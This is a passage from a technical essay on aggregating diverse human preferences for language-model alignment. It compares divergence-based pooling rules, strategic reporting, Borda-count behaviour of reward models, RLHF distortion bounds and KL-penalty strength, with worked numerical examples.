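An answer gets a large share under a high α if at least one group gives it often, but under a low α only if no group avoids it. This is why B's "high" gets its largest share under chi-squared, which has a high α. When α is minus infinity, the weights no longer matter, and "middle" gets the largest share because even the group that gives it least often does so 8% of the time.

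Park and colleagues connect divergences to pools in their Theorem 5.2, but the theorem has an error at α = 0, where it pairs KL with the geometric (logarithmic) pool. Their mechanism minimizes the sum of d(pᵢ, q), with the person's distribution first. Under their definition, that sum is forward KL, so the linear pool minimizes it. Their appendix supports this reading, since it shows that their divergence approaches KL(p || q) as α approaches 1, not 0. The theorem is correct at α = 0 only with the arguments reversed, as KL(q || pᵢ). A developer who followed it as written would use the logarithmic pool for A and B and get a weighted forward KL of 0.50 instead of the linear pool's 0.42.

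The family also has a reading in terms of rewards. If opinions follow the Plackett-Luce model, and everyone's rewards have a common zero, pooling opinions with a given α is the same as scoring each answer by

(1/α) ln Σ wᵢ exp(α rᵢ(y))

and turning the scores back into probabilities. At α = 0 this score is the average reward, so the logarithmic pool is the utilitarian one. At minus infinity it is the lowest reward that anyone gets from the answer.

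The linear pool (α = 1) favours unequal rewards, while the utilitarian rule depends only on their total. Suppose one answer gives two people rewards of 0 and 2, and another gives each of them 1. The averages are the same, but at α = 1 the unequal answer scores 1.43 and the equal one scores 1. Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, a more even distribution of rewards is better, other things being equal. Park and colleagues list this principle among the axioms that their rules satisfy, but every positive α violates it. The linear pool maximizes the Nash product if welfare is the chance of hearing one's favourite answer, but it is less egalitarian than a plain sum if welfare is reward.

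### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Total variation and W1 are metrics, which means that they are symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality: going from A to B by way of some third distribution is never shorter than going directly. For any q, therefore, D(B, q) is at least D(A, B) − D(A, q), and

w_A D(A, q) + w_B D(B, q) ≥ w_B D(A, B) + (w_A − w_B) D(A, q)

If A has more weight than B, the right-hand side is smallest when D(A, q) is zero. Copying A achieves that minimum, so the best target is A's own distribution. In the example, both total variation and W1 give (0.90, 0.08, 0.02).

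Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023) prove in *Wasserstein medians* that, for any number of groups, a distribution shared by groups with more than half of the total weight is the only minimizer. The result holds for every metric, including unsquared W2 and the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

It also makes the target unstable when the groups are close in size. At 50/50, every mixture of A and B is equally good. If A's share fell from 51% to 49%, the model would output "low" 5% of the time instead of 90%. A random survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so sampling error alone could determine which of the two models the developer trains.

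Total variation and W1 can disagree when no distribution has a majority. Suppose 40% of people have "low" as their only answer, 35% "middle" and 25% "high", and each person is counted separately. Minimizing total variation gives a model that always outputs "low", the most popular answer. Minimizing W1 gives one that always outputs "middle", the median, which has the smallest average distance from people's answers. The linear pool is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). The logarithmic pool is undefined because each answer has zero probability in at least one person's distribution.

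Squared W2 behaves more like an average of positions. To find the best compromise on an ordered scale, we number the answers 0, 1 and 2, sort each group's answers from lowest to highest, and match them by rank. Between the 20th and the 90th percentile, A's answer is "low" and B's is "high". Their weighted average position is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so that 70% of the probability should go to a point a little below "middle". If the model can give only the three original answers, it goes to the nearest one, "middle". Treating the other percentiles likewise gives (0.20, 0.78, 0.02).

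Rounding to the nearest answer makes this result sensitive to the weights as well. If B's weight fell below 25%, the average position over those percentiles would drop below 0.5, so the nearest answer would be "low" and the best model would match A exactly.

A middle answer is a reasonable compromise when the scale measures something real, such as how much money to spend. It is harder to defend when the numbers are only labels, or when the middle is a distinct position that people at both ends reject. Because the data can't establish how far apart the answers are, the developer has to decide, and with squared W2 that decision can determine most of the model's output.

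### Who gains and who loses

The table shows how far each pool is from each group, by total variation (TV) and by W1.

| Divergence minimized | Pool (low, middle, high) | TV from A | TV from B | W1 from A | W1 from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | (0.645, 0.101, 0.254) | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 1.14 |
| Reverse KL | (0.71, 0.18, 0.11) | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 1.34 |
| Total variation or W1 | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.63 |
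| Squared W2 | (0.20, 0.78, 0.02) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

A does best when the developer minimizes total variation or W1, and worst when the developer minimizes squared W2. Although the logarithmic pool gives minorities a veto, A prefers it to the linear pool because A avoids "high" more strongly than B avoids "low" and also has more weight.

For B, the ranking depends on how bad its members find "middle". If they find it as bad as "low", total variation describes their loss and the linear pool is best for them, because the model answers "high" a quarter of the time. If they find it half as bad as "low", W1 describes their loss and squared W2 is best, even though the model then answers "high" only 2% of the time.

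Squared W2 most clearly benefits the people in both groups who would have said "middle". They make up about 10% of the population, fewer than the supporters of either other answer, but they hear their own answer 78% of the time.

All of these pools minimize a sum of losses. A developer could instead minimize the largest KL among the groups, which protects whichever group is worst off.

### When people exaggerate

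The discussion so far assumes that the groups report their opinions honestly. If they know how the developer will merge the reports, they may get a target they prefer by exaggerating.

Exaggeration has a limited effect under the linear pool, because a group with 30% of the weight can never move more than 30% of the probability. If B claimed to want "high" every time, the pool would move from (0.645, 0.101, 0.254) to (0.63, 0.056, 0.314), and its total variation distance from B's true answer would fall only from 0.595 to 0.58.

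The logarithmic pool has no such limit. Suppose B reports "high" 99.985% of the time, "middle" 0.015% and "low" about once in 74 million answers. The pool is then (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), which is exactly what B wants. Any group with some weight can get the pool it wants in this way if it knows what the others will report and can report small enough probabilities. A developer can reduce the problem by setting a minimum share for each answer, but the choice of minimum also affects the result.

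Park and colleagues give an example for the rule at α = −∞, which takes the smallest share reported for each answer and rescales these shares to sum to 1. One labeler thinks two answers should get shares of (0.6, 0.4), and everyone else thinks (0.2, 0.8). If everyone reports honestly, the smallest shares are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to (1/3, 2/3). If the one labeler instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the smallest shares are 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to the (0.6, 0.4) that labeler wants, no matter how many others there are.

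Their remedy is to charge each labeler for the harm that their report does to everyone else:

fee = others' total divergence from the pool − the smallest total divergence the others could have had without this person

A labeler who pays this fee bears their own loss plus everyone else's, apart from a term they can't influence. The developer's rule minimizes the total reported loss, so the labeler can do no better than report honestly.

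This works for A and B under forward KL if each group acts as a single reporter. When B is honest, its fee is 0.7 × KL(A || pool), or 0.16. If B claims to want only "high", its weighted loss falls by 0.024 but its fee rises by 0.045, so exaggerating leaves B worse off. The guarantee holds only if the pool minimizes the same divergence that the fee uses. A developer who followed Theorem 5.2 as written would lose the guarantee, because the theorem combines the logarithmic pool with forward KL fees.

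The scheme has practical problems. Companies normally pay labelers rather than charge them, though Park and colleagues suggest that a company could adjust the payments or a government could levy a tax. The fee is also designed for people who would all pay the same amount for a given reduction in divergence. And if the chosen divergence doesn't match people's real losses, they may do better by answering dishonestly.

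Work on public budgets offers a way to discourage lying without payments. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) consider voters who each propose how to divide a budget among several projects. A voter's loss is the L1 distance between their proposal and the outcome, which is twice the total variation. The mean of the proposals is easy to manipulate because a voter who wants a 60/40 split can propose 100/0 to pull the mean towards 60/40. But the division that minimizes the total L1 distance is truthful, meaning no voter can bring the outcome closer to their preferred division by lying. It is also Pareto-optimal, so no other division would help one voter without hurting another.

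Minimizing total L1 distance has the same drawback that total variation has for A and B. If 100 voters want to spend everything on one project and 99 want to spend everything on another, the first project gets the whole budget. The rule is therefore not proportional as Freeman and colleagues define it, which requires that when every voter wants to fund a single project, each project's share of the budget equals its share of the voters. In the two-group example, the rule's truthfulness also does little for B, which can't gain from lying mainly because nothing it reports has any effect.

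Freeman and colleagues then construct a rule that is both truthful and proportional. With two projects and n voters, it works as follows:

1. List every voter's proposed share for the first project.
2. Add n + 1 "phantom" proposals, spaced evenly from 0 to 1.
3. Take the median of the whole list.

A median depends only on how many proposals lie on each side of it, so voters can't change it by exaggerating in the direction they already favour. If 100 voters back one project and 99 back another, the median is a phantom at 100/199, so the first project gets just over half of the budget.

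With three or more projects, the projects' medians may not add up to one, so the rule starts all the phantoms at zero and spreads them upwards until the medians do. For seven people with A's distribution and three with B's, the result is (0.595, 0.150, 0.255). This is close to the linear pool, and slightly better for B. If B's members claimed to want only "high", they would get (0.644, 0.080, 0.276), which is further from what they want.

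However, the rule isn't always Pareto-optimal. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) reports a proof that no rule can be truthful, proportional and Pareto-efficient at once. It also shows that if a truthful rule treats all voters alike and all projects alike, and responds continuously to the proposals, then in some cases its total variation distance from the linear pool (the mean) is 0.25 with two projects and 0.33 with three. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) gives a rule for three projects whose worst-case distance is very close to 0.33.

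Language model developers could use these rules for a question with a few fixed answers. But the rules remove the incentive to lie only for people whose losses follow L1 distance. Someone with forward KL losses, who cares a great deal about whether a rare answer stays in the merged target, might still gain by lying.

A simpler option is to ask each person for a single answer and set each answer's target probability to the share of people who named it. This linear pool is proportional. It is also truthful for people who only want to maximize the chance of hearing their favourite answer, because naming a different one would only move their share of the probability away from it.

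Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026), in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, prove that a single corrupted distribution can move the squared W2 compromise arbitrarily far. This requires a scale without end points, such as an amount of money, so having only three fixed answers limits the shift. The W1 compromise cannot be moved arbitrarily far until about half of the distributions are corrupt, but they note that a corrupt minority may still shift it considerably.

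One proposal is to add a penalty to the W1 objective equal to the squared distance from a fixed anchor, much as RLHF keeps a policy near its reference. This limits each group's influence, and the limit is lower for groups with less weight. The recommendation platform Tournesol already uses rules with a similar guarantee. However, the anchor can pull the result away from an answer on which everyone agrees.

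### Arguing from a divergence to a pool, and back

If the right way to pool opinions is to minimize a weighted sum of divergences, an argument for a particular divergence is also an argument for the pooling rule it implies. Conversely, a developer who finds a pooling rule unacceptable has a reason to reject the divergence behind it. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2018) calls such results "philosophical booster rockets" because they support no conclusion by themselves but extend arguments that people already accept. He writes about experts' probabilities, such as two epidemiologists' estimates of when the next flu pandemic will come. He minimizes divergence because he thinks a merged opinion should change the original ones as little as possible.

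Choosing a pool does not always settle which divergence to use. Pettigrew considers the additive Bregman divergences, which measure how far a convex function lies above its tangent and include KL and the sum of squared differences. He proves that they all give the linear pool when the experts' distributions come first, as in D(pᵢ, q). A developer who is convinced that the target should be proportional therefore has as much reason to use squared differences as forward KL. When the order is reversed, as in D(q, pᵢ), only squared differences (up to a constant multiple) give the linear pool, and only KL gives the geometric mean.

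One argument for the linear pool doesn't carry over from beliefs to values. Pettigrew shows that if experts pool their probabilities in any other way, there is always an alternative that every one of them expects to be more accurate. This argument relies on accuracy, which is undefined when a question has no correct answer.

Two of the other arguments he reviews do carry over, but they support opposite conclusions. The first favours the logarithmic pool and concerns removing an answer. Suppose the developer decides that the model must never say "low". Removing "low" from the linear pool and rescaling leaves "middle" with 28% and "high" with 72%. But if the developer removes "low" from each group's distribution before pooling, "middle" gets 61%. Most of A's probability was on "low", so removing it after pooling takes away most of A's influence, while removing it beforehand lets A keep its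 70% weight. With the logarithmic pool, "middle" gets 61% in either order.

The second argument favours the linear pool, because the probability it gives an answer does not depend on how finely the developer divides up the other answers. If the developer merges "middle" and "high" into a single answer before pooling, the linear pool still gives "low" 64.5% of the time. The logarithmic pool's share of "low" falls from 71% to 66%, although nobody has changed their mind. This matters for a language model because it can phrase the same opinion in thousands of ways, and someone has to decide which phrasings count as the same answer.

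## Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons

The pooling rules above need each group's distribution over answers. Most developers have only comparisons, and they fit a single reward model to all of them without using any record of who chose what. Fitting one model merges people's preferences, as a pooling rule does, before the developer adds any penalty.

### The log loss is a forward KL

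Suppose a share s of the annotators who saw answers y and z chose y. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a share σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Write m for this prediction. The usual training loss, the log loss, is then

−s ln m − (1 − s) ln(1 − m) = KL(observed choices || predicted choices) + entropy of the observed choices

The entropy doesn't depend on the rewards. Minimizing the log loss therefore minimizes forward KL, summed over pairs of answers and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

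Because forward KL leads to the linear pool, the target for each pair is the average of everyone's choice probabilities. With only two answers, the reward model can match this target exactly. With three or more it usually can't, because a single reward per answer has to account for every pair. Suppose the members of A and B choose between two answers in proportion to the shares in their group's distribution:

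| Choice | A | B | 70/30 average | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low over middle | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Low over high | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Middle over high | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Converting the fitted rewards back into a distribution over the three answers gives (0.55, 0.26, 0.19). This differs from both the linear pool, (0.645, 0.101, 0.254), and the logarithmic pool, (0.71, 0.18, 0.11). "Middle" gets 26%, more than either group gives it (8% for A and 15% for B). The groups' strong and opposite views of "low" and "high" partly cancel when averaged, which pulls all three rewards closer together. Using forward KL on pairs therefore gives a different compromise from using it on whole distributions.

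### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooled fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. In elections, the Borda count gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower, which produces the same order.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the log loss, a small change in r(y) makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every answer y,

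Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ (share who chose y over z)

where both sums run over the other answers z. The fitted model must therefore predict the right total of wins for each answer, even if it gets the individual pairs wrong. In the table, "low" has an observed total of 0.72 + 0.70 = 1.42 and a fitted total of 0.68 + 0.74 = 1.42. In the model, an answer with a higher reward also has a higher total of wins. The rewards must then be in the same order as the observed totals.

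The theorem assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. If the developer trains a policy on this reward model with almost no penalty, the policy will nearly always give the Borda winner, which is "low" for A and B.

### When this helps a minority and when it hurts one

Suppose ten people always choose the answer they prefer. From best to worst, six rank the answers low, middle, high, and the other four rank them middle, high, low.

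| Answer | Against low | Against middle | Against high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Middle | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| High | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

"Middle" has the highest Borda count, although six people in ten put "low" first, so "low" beats each of the others head to head. The fitted model matches the totals by predicting that 58% of people prefer "middle" to "low", when only 40% do. The majority therefore gets its second choice, which is the minority's favourite.

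Now suppose the four people rank the answers high, middle, low. "Middle" beats "high" only 60% of the time, so its average falls to 50% and "low", the minority's last choice, wins with 60%. This could be a poor outcome. If everyone valued their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their last at 0, "middle" would give an average welfare of 0.9 and "low" only 0.6. The Borda count misses this difference because it counts how many answers a person ranks below a given one, not how much less the person likes them.

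Siththaranjan and colleagues express this as a formula. When people always choose the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile across everyone's rankings. Extreme likes and dislikes therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities. In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students. These students would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out. This slightly helps most users but badly harms those who need the money. But they point out that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

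The result also depends on which other answers the developer includes. Suppose the second version of the electorate also compares two slightly worse copies of "high", which everyone ranks directly below the original. "High" beats both copies every time, so its average rises from 40% to 70% and it overtakes "low", which stays at 60%, even though everyone ranks the original three answers as before. In practice, a language model writes the answers that annotators compare, so the phrasings it tends to produce can affect which opinion wins.

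Borda count also rewards exaggeration. In the first version, the majority could make "low" win by falsely ranking "middle" last, which would cut the average for "middle" from 70% to 40%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a defence by Kleine Buening and colleagues that fits separate reward models and takes their median. This only approximately removes the incentive to lie.

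### How much average welfare is lost

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, however many there are.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how large the resulting loss can be. It assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the person picks y over z with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(z))). When the sharpness κ is zero, people choose at random, and as κ grows, they almost always pick the answer they like better. The paper writes κ as β, but κ is a property of the annotators, unlike the penalty strength β in the RLHF objective, which the developer can lower at will.

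The distortion of a training method is

highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

for the population on which this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose people choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, which makes κ about 4.6. Suppose also that about 10.5% of the population gets a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from the others, while everyone else gets 0 from that answer and 0.05 from each of the others. The minority nearly always chooses its answer, but the majority chooses against it only 56% of the time because its preference is weak. As a result, every pair splits 50/50. The minority's answer has an average utility of 0.105 and the others have 0.045, but the comparisons don't show which answer is the minority's. If there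 are many answers, a method that has to guess will almost always pick a different one and get less than half of the achievable welfare.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. Their bounds, for unlimited data, are:

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between about κ and a multiple of κ² | can grow exponentially with κ |
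| Nash learning | about κ/2 | about κ/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about κ/2 | at least about κ/2 |

These are approximations for large κ. At κ = 4.6, the exact bounds guarantee that Nash learning gets at least 43% of the best achievable welfare (a distortion of 2.34), and that RLHF without a KL limit gets at least 18% (a distortion of 5.5).

The KL limit keeps KL(policy || reference) below some value. Gölz and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the usual penalty, in the sense that a policy trained with the penalty is also the best by its own method's objective among policies no further from the reference. The distortion compares the policy with the best alternative within the same limit.

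A limit meant to keep training safe can make RLHF so much worse because it can force a choice between answers whose rewards the data barely determine. Take three answers, a, b and c, again with κ = 4.6. For 96% of people, c is worth 1, a is worth about 0.22 and b is worth nothing. For the other 4%, b is worth 1 and the other two are worth nothing. Suppose nearly all the comparisons that include a or b are against c. Then b beats c 4.9% of the time, thanks to the 4% who value it, and a beats c 4.6% of the time, so b gets a higher reward than a.

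This does no harm if the policy is free to give c, which has the highest reward. But suppose the reference policy almost never gives c and splits its answers between a and b. Within a modest KL limit, the policy can't raise the probability of c by much, so it moves nearly all the probability to b. The average utility is then 0.04, when it could have been 0.21. With κ = 10 and a much smaller minority, similar figures make the ratio between the achievable and actual utility about 500 to 1.

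### Whether the exponential loss is realistic

The example depends on c being common in the comparisons and very rare in the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", shows that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) The reply analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer caps how extreme a reward can be. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. For a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to κB. If the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of κ, which is the best rate any method can achieve.

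The two papers are consistent, because Gölz and colleagues allowed any mismatch and left open what happens without one. The size of B matters in practice. A developer who asks annotators to compare the reference policy's own answers can expect a small mismatch, while one who reuses a public dataset of other models' answers may have a large one. Gölz and colleagues also show that if the answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed κ.

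Worst cases may also be a poor guide to ordinary ones. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from human ratings of four coffees, then used held-out ratings to measure welfare. Even for the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of only 1.28. Coffee is an easy case, though, and people may disagree more strongly about politics or religion.

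A model can also have low distortion while ignoring a minority, because distortion depends only on average utility. If 70% of people get a utility of 1 from "low" and 30% get 1 from "high", a model that always outputs "low" gives the highest possible average utility, so its distortion is 1.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Developers can avoid the Borda count by changing what they fit to the comparisons. With no penalty, the main alternatives give these results for the first ten-person electorate and for groups A and B:

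| Rule | Ten people | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss (Borda count) | always "middle" | always "low" |
| Nash learning | always "low" | always "low" |
| Sign estimator | always "low" | always "low" |
| Proportional rule | (0.60, 0.40, 0) | (0.55, 0.22, 0.23) |

Nash learning dispenses with rewards. It treats training as a game in which two policies each give an answer and a random person picks the better one. The developer looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent q:

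maximize over π the minimum over q of [chance that π's answer wins − chance that q's answer wins]

Without a KL limit, this is a voting rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984 under the name "maximal lotteries". If one answer beats every other head to head, the policy always gives that answer, which is why "low" wins in both examples.

The policy mixes answers when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers low, middle, high; 35% rank them middle, high, low; and 25% rank them high, low, middle. "Low" beats "middle" by 65 to 35, "middle" beats "high" by 75 to 25, and "high" beats "low" by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery gives "low" 50% of the time, "middle" 20% and "high" 30%, and no other policy can beat it. The mixture isn't proportional, since 35% of people like "middle" best but the policy gives it only 20% of the time. The Borda count would select "middle" every time.

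The welfare guarantee follows from the fact that the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. For a person who gets utility u from one answer and v from another, the chance of choosing the first satisfies

σ(κ(u − v)) − ½ ≤ κ(Lu − ℓv), with L = ¼ and ℓ = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ

because the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, and above the straight line to its value at κ, for all positive differences up to κ. Averaging over people and answers, L times the Nash policy's welfare must be at least ℓ times the best policy's welfare. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which is 2.34 when κ is 4.6. The argument doesn't depend on how the developer chose the pairs or on which reference policy sets the limit.

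In return, the developer has to solve a game between two policies instead of maximizing a fixed reward. The policy can also leave a minority with nothing, as it does with B. Brodkey and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers only the population as a whole. They extend it to named groups by giving different users different policies.

### The sign estimator: total variation instead of forward KL

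Another option is to keep the reward model and change the loss. Aouad and colleagues propose a "sign estimator", which minimizes the number of comparisons that the reward model puts in the wrong order, regardless of how far apart the two rewards are.

This amounts to a change of divergence. As with single survey answers, the total variation between one annotator's choice and the model's prediction is one minus the probability that the model gives to that choice. Because a raw count of errors is hard to train on, Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation. Up to a constant and a scale factor, it equals the total variation between each choice and a Bradley-Terry prediction with adjustable sharpness. Replacing forward KL with total variation thus replaces the Borda count with a rule that follows majorities. If the reward model can give each answer any score, and every pair appears equally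 often, this rule selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices, and voting theorists call it the Kemeny rule.

Aouad and colleagues prove that the sign estimator ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, while the log loss can fail even then. They tested both methods on 200 simulated people, using GPT-4o-mini to judge pairs of answers for them based on real interview responses. The log loss disagreed with the true average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. Sorting the simulated people into two clusters and fitting a reward model to each also did better than the ordinary log loss, but not better than the sign estimator.

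The method needs more data. Its theoretical error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many. Minimizing the error count exactly can also be computationally intractable. More importantly, the symmetry assumption excludes the cases that should worry a developer most. In the earlier example of a mildly pleased majority and a badly harmed minority, slightly more than half of the choices favour the harmful option, so the sign estimator gives the same wrong answer as the log loss.

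### Other losses and the limits of the reward model

Changing the loss doesn't always change the voting rule. Gölz and colleagues note that IPO, a variant of DPO that works directly with win rates, maximizes the Borda count when there is no penalty, as DPO and RLHF do. A developer could therefore switch between the three without changing whose preferences prevail.

Other changes target a particular defect. Procaccia and colleagues (2025) reweight the Bradley-Terry loss so that near-duplicate answers have little effect on the result. The developer then has to decide how to measure the similarity of two answers, which is much like choosing the distances in Wasserstein.

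Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a whole distribution of scores for each answer, so that disagreement shows up as a wide spread. They trained reward models on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts. When the researchers used a low percentile of the distribution as the score, that share fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. Using a low percentile protects the people who dislike an answer most, but it can also let a few objectors rule out an answer that most people want.

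All these methods rely on a reward model that can represent the ranking that minimizes its loss. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows what can happen when it can't, focusing on Pareto optimality, the requirement that if every voter prefers one answer to another, the reward model should too. The voters in the paper are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a few principles are more likely to agree on a comparison than thousands of people.

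Ge and colleagues showed that a linear reward model can violate this requirement. Hollender and Kraiczy later proved that more flexible models, such as polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width, can violate it too under a broad class of convex losses that includes the log loss. In their example, helpfulness has two-thirds of the votes and harmlessness one-third. The two principles favor different answers in every pair except one, whose answers are almost identical. Hollender and Kraiczy choose the disputed answers so that the rewards that fit them best fall whenever helpfulness and harmlessness both rise. Ranking the undisputed pair correctly would barely reduce the loss, so the model ranks it incorrectly.

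The proof builds a special dataset for each size of model, so it doesn't show that large reward models often make such mistakes. A model that can set each answer's score freely would avoid them on complete data, because an answer that everyone ranks above another also has the higher Borda count. Still, the construction shows that unanimous agreement does little to prevent these mistakes when other comparisons dominate the loss.

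Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the data instead of the loss. Under further assumptions, they recover Pareto optimality for linear reward models if the two answers in every pair are the same distance apart in the space that represents answers, and the directions from one answer to the other are evenly spread. Real datasets are far from this ideal, but a developer could move closer by choosing or reweighting pairs. Even with ideal data, the fitted reward may contradict a consistent majority ranking.

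### Population-proportional alignment

None of the rules so far is designed to give each answer in proportion to the number of people who like it best. Kim and colleagues (2025) propose a way to pursue this goal, proportional alignment, using comparisons. This is difficult because comparisons don't directly show how many people like each answer best.

Anyone whose favourite answer is y would choose it over every other answer, so y's lowest win rate against any rival is an upper limit on the share of people who favour y. A simple rule gives each answer a probability proportional to its limit. In the ten-person electorate, the limits are 0.6 for "low", 0.4 for "middle" and 0 for "high". They add up to one, so the model matches people's first choices exactly.

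For A and B, the limits are 0.70, 0.28 and 0.30, which add up to 1.28. Dividing by this total gives (0.55, 0.22, 0.23), compared with a linear pool of (0.645, 0.101, 0.254). The rule guarantees that each answer gets at least 1/1.28, or 78%, of its true share. "Middle" gets twice its share because the comparisons are equally consistent with a population in which it is the favourite of 28% of people. With more answers, the total can be much larger, which weakens the guarantee. A developer who can ask people directly for their favourite answer will get a more accurate target.

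Proportionality can also reduce average welfare. Suppose again that people in the ten-person electorate value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their last at 0. Average welfare is 0.74 under the proportional model and 0.94 under a model that always says "middle", the Borda winner. The four people in the minority do much worse under the proportional model because they hear their last choice 60% of the time.

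## Setting the strength of the reverse KL penalty

After fitting the reward model, the developer has to choose the penalty strength β for training the policy on it. At the values developers normally use, a 60/40 split among annotators produces a model that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

### The policy that standard RLHF aims at

The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective has already come up in connection with the logarithmic pool:

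π*(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π,

average reward − β × KL(π || reference) = β ln Z − β × KL(π || π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. If the model can't represent π* exactly, the best policy is the one it can represent with the smallest reverse KL from π*. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) therefore recommends thinking of RLHF as matching a target distribution rather than as maximizing a reward with a penalty.

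### Raising population shares to the power 1/β

Suppose annotators compare two answers. The Bradley-Terry model can then fit their choices exactly, which makes exp(r(y)) proportional to the share of people who chose y. Substituting this into the formula gives the main result of Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*:

π*(y) is proportional to reference(y) × share(y)^(1/β)

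Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes about a million to one, and the majority's answer appears 99.9999% of the time. A 60/40 split becomes 58 to 1, or 98%. At β = 0.01, even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2. At β = 1, the model gives each answer in proportion to its share.

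These figures assume that the developer uses the rewards from the Bradley-Terry fit without rescaling them. Dividing every reward by ten has the same effect on π* as multiplying β by ten, so two projects with the same β can have different exponents if they scale their rewards differently.

For tasks where a checker marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0), Dymetman suggests a setting that is easier to interpret. The developer chooses what share of answers should be right and calculates β from it. To reach 90%, β has to be 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. A developer could do the same for opinions. For a view with 60% support to get 70% of the answers, β has to be about 0.48 if the reference policy splits evenly between the two views.

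With more than two answers, the power applies to the distribution that the fitted rewards imply, not to people's actual first choices. For groups A and B, that distribution was (0.55, 0.26, 0.19). With an even reference, β = 1 would reproduce it. At β = 0.1, the model would answer "low" 99.9% of the time and "high", which a quarter of the population wants, less than once in 30,000 answers. In the first ten-person electorate, where six people put "low" first but "middle" has the highest Borda count, the same settings give "middle" more than 95% of the time. A small β amplifies whichever answer the reward model ranks first, which isn't always the majority's favourite.

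### Penalty strength as aversion to inequality

Suppose each person has one favourite answer, and their welfare is the probability that the model gives it. Suppose also that the rewards match the shares of people who favour each answer, and that the reference policy gives every answer the same probability. The policy that RLHF aims at then maximizes isoelastic welfare with an inequality aversion of exactly β.

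Let s(y) be the share of people whose favourite answer is y. With inequality aversion α, the isoelastic function ranks policies by Σ s(y) π(y)^(1−α) (the smallest sum is best if α is above 1). At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another makes no difference to the sum, so s(y) π(y)^(−α) is the same for every answer. π(y) is therefore proportional to s(y)^(1/α), which is the RLHF policy with β = α.

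For the poll on AI, the results are:

| β | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Nearest welfare function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% | less than one in a billion | Utilitarian sum |
| 0.5 | 84% | 15% | 1% | Between sum and Nash product |
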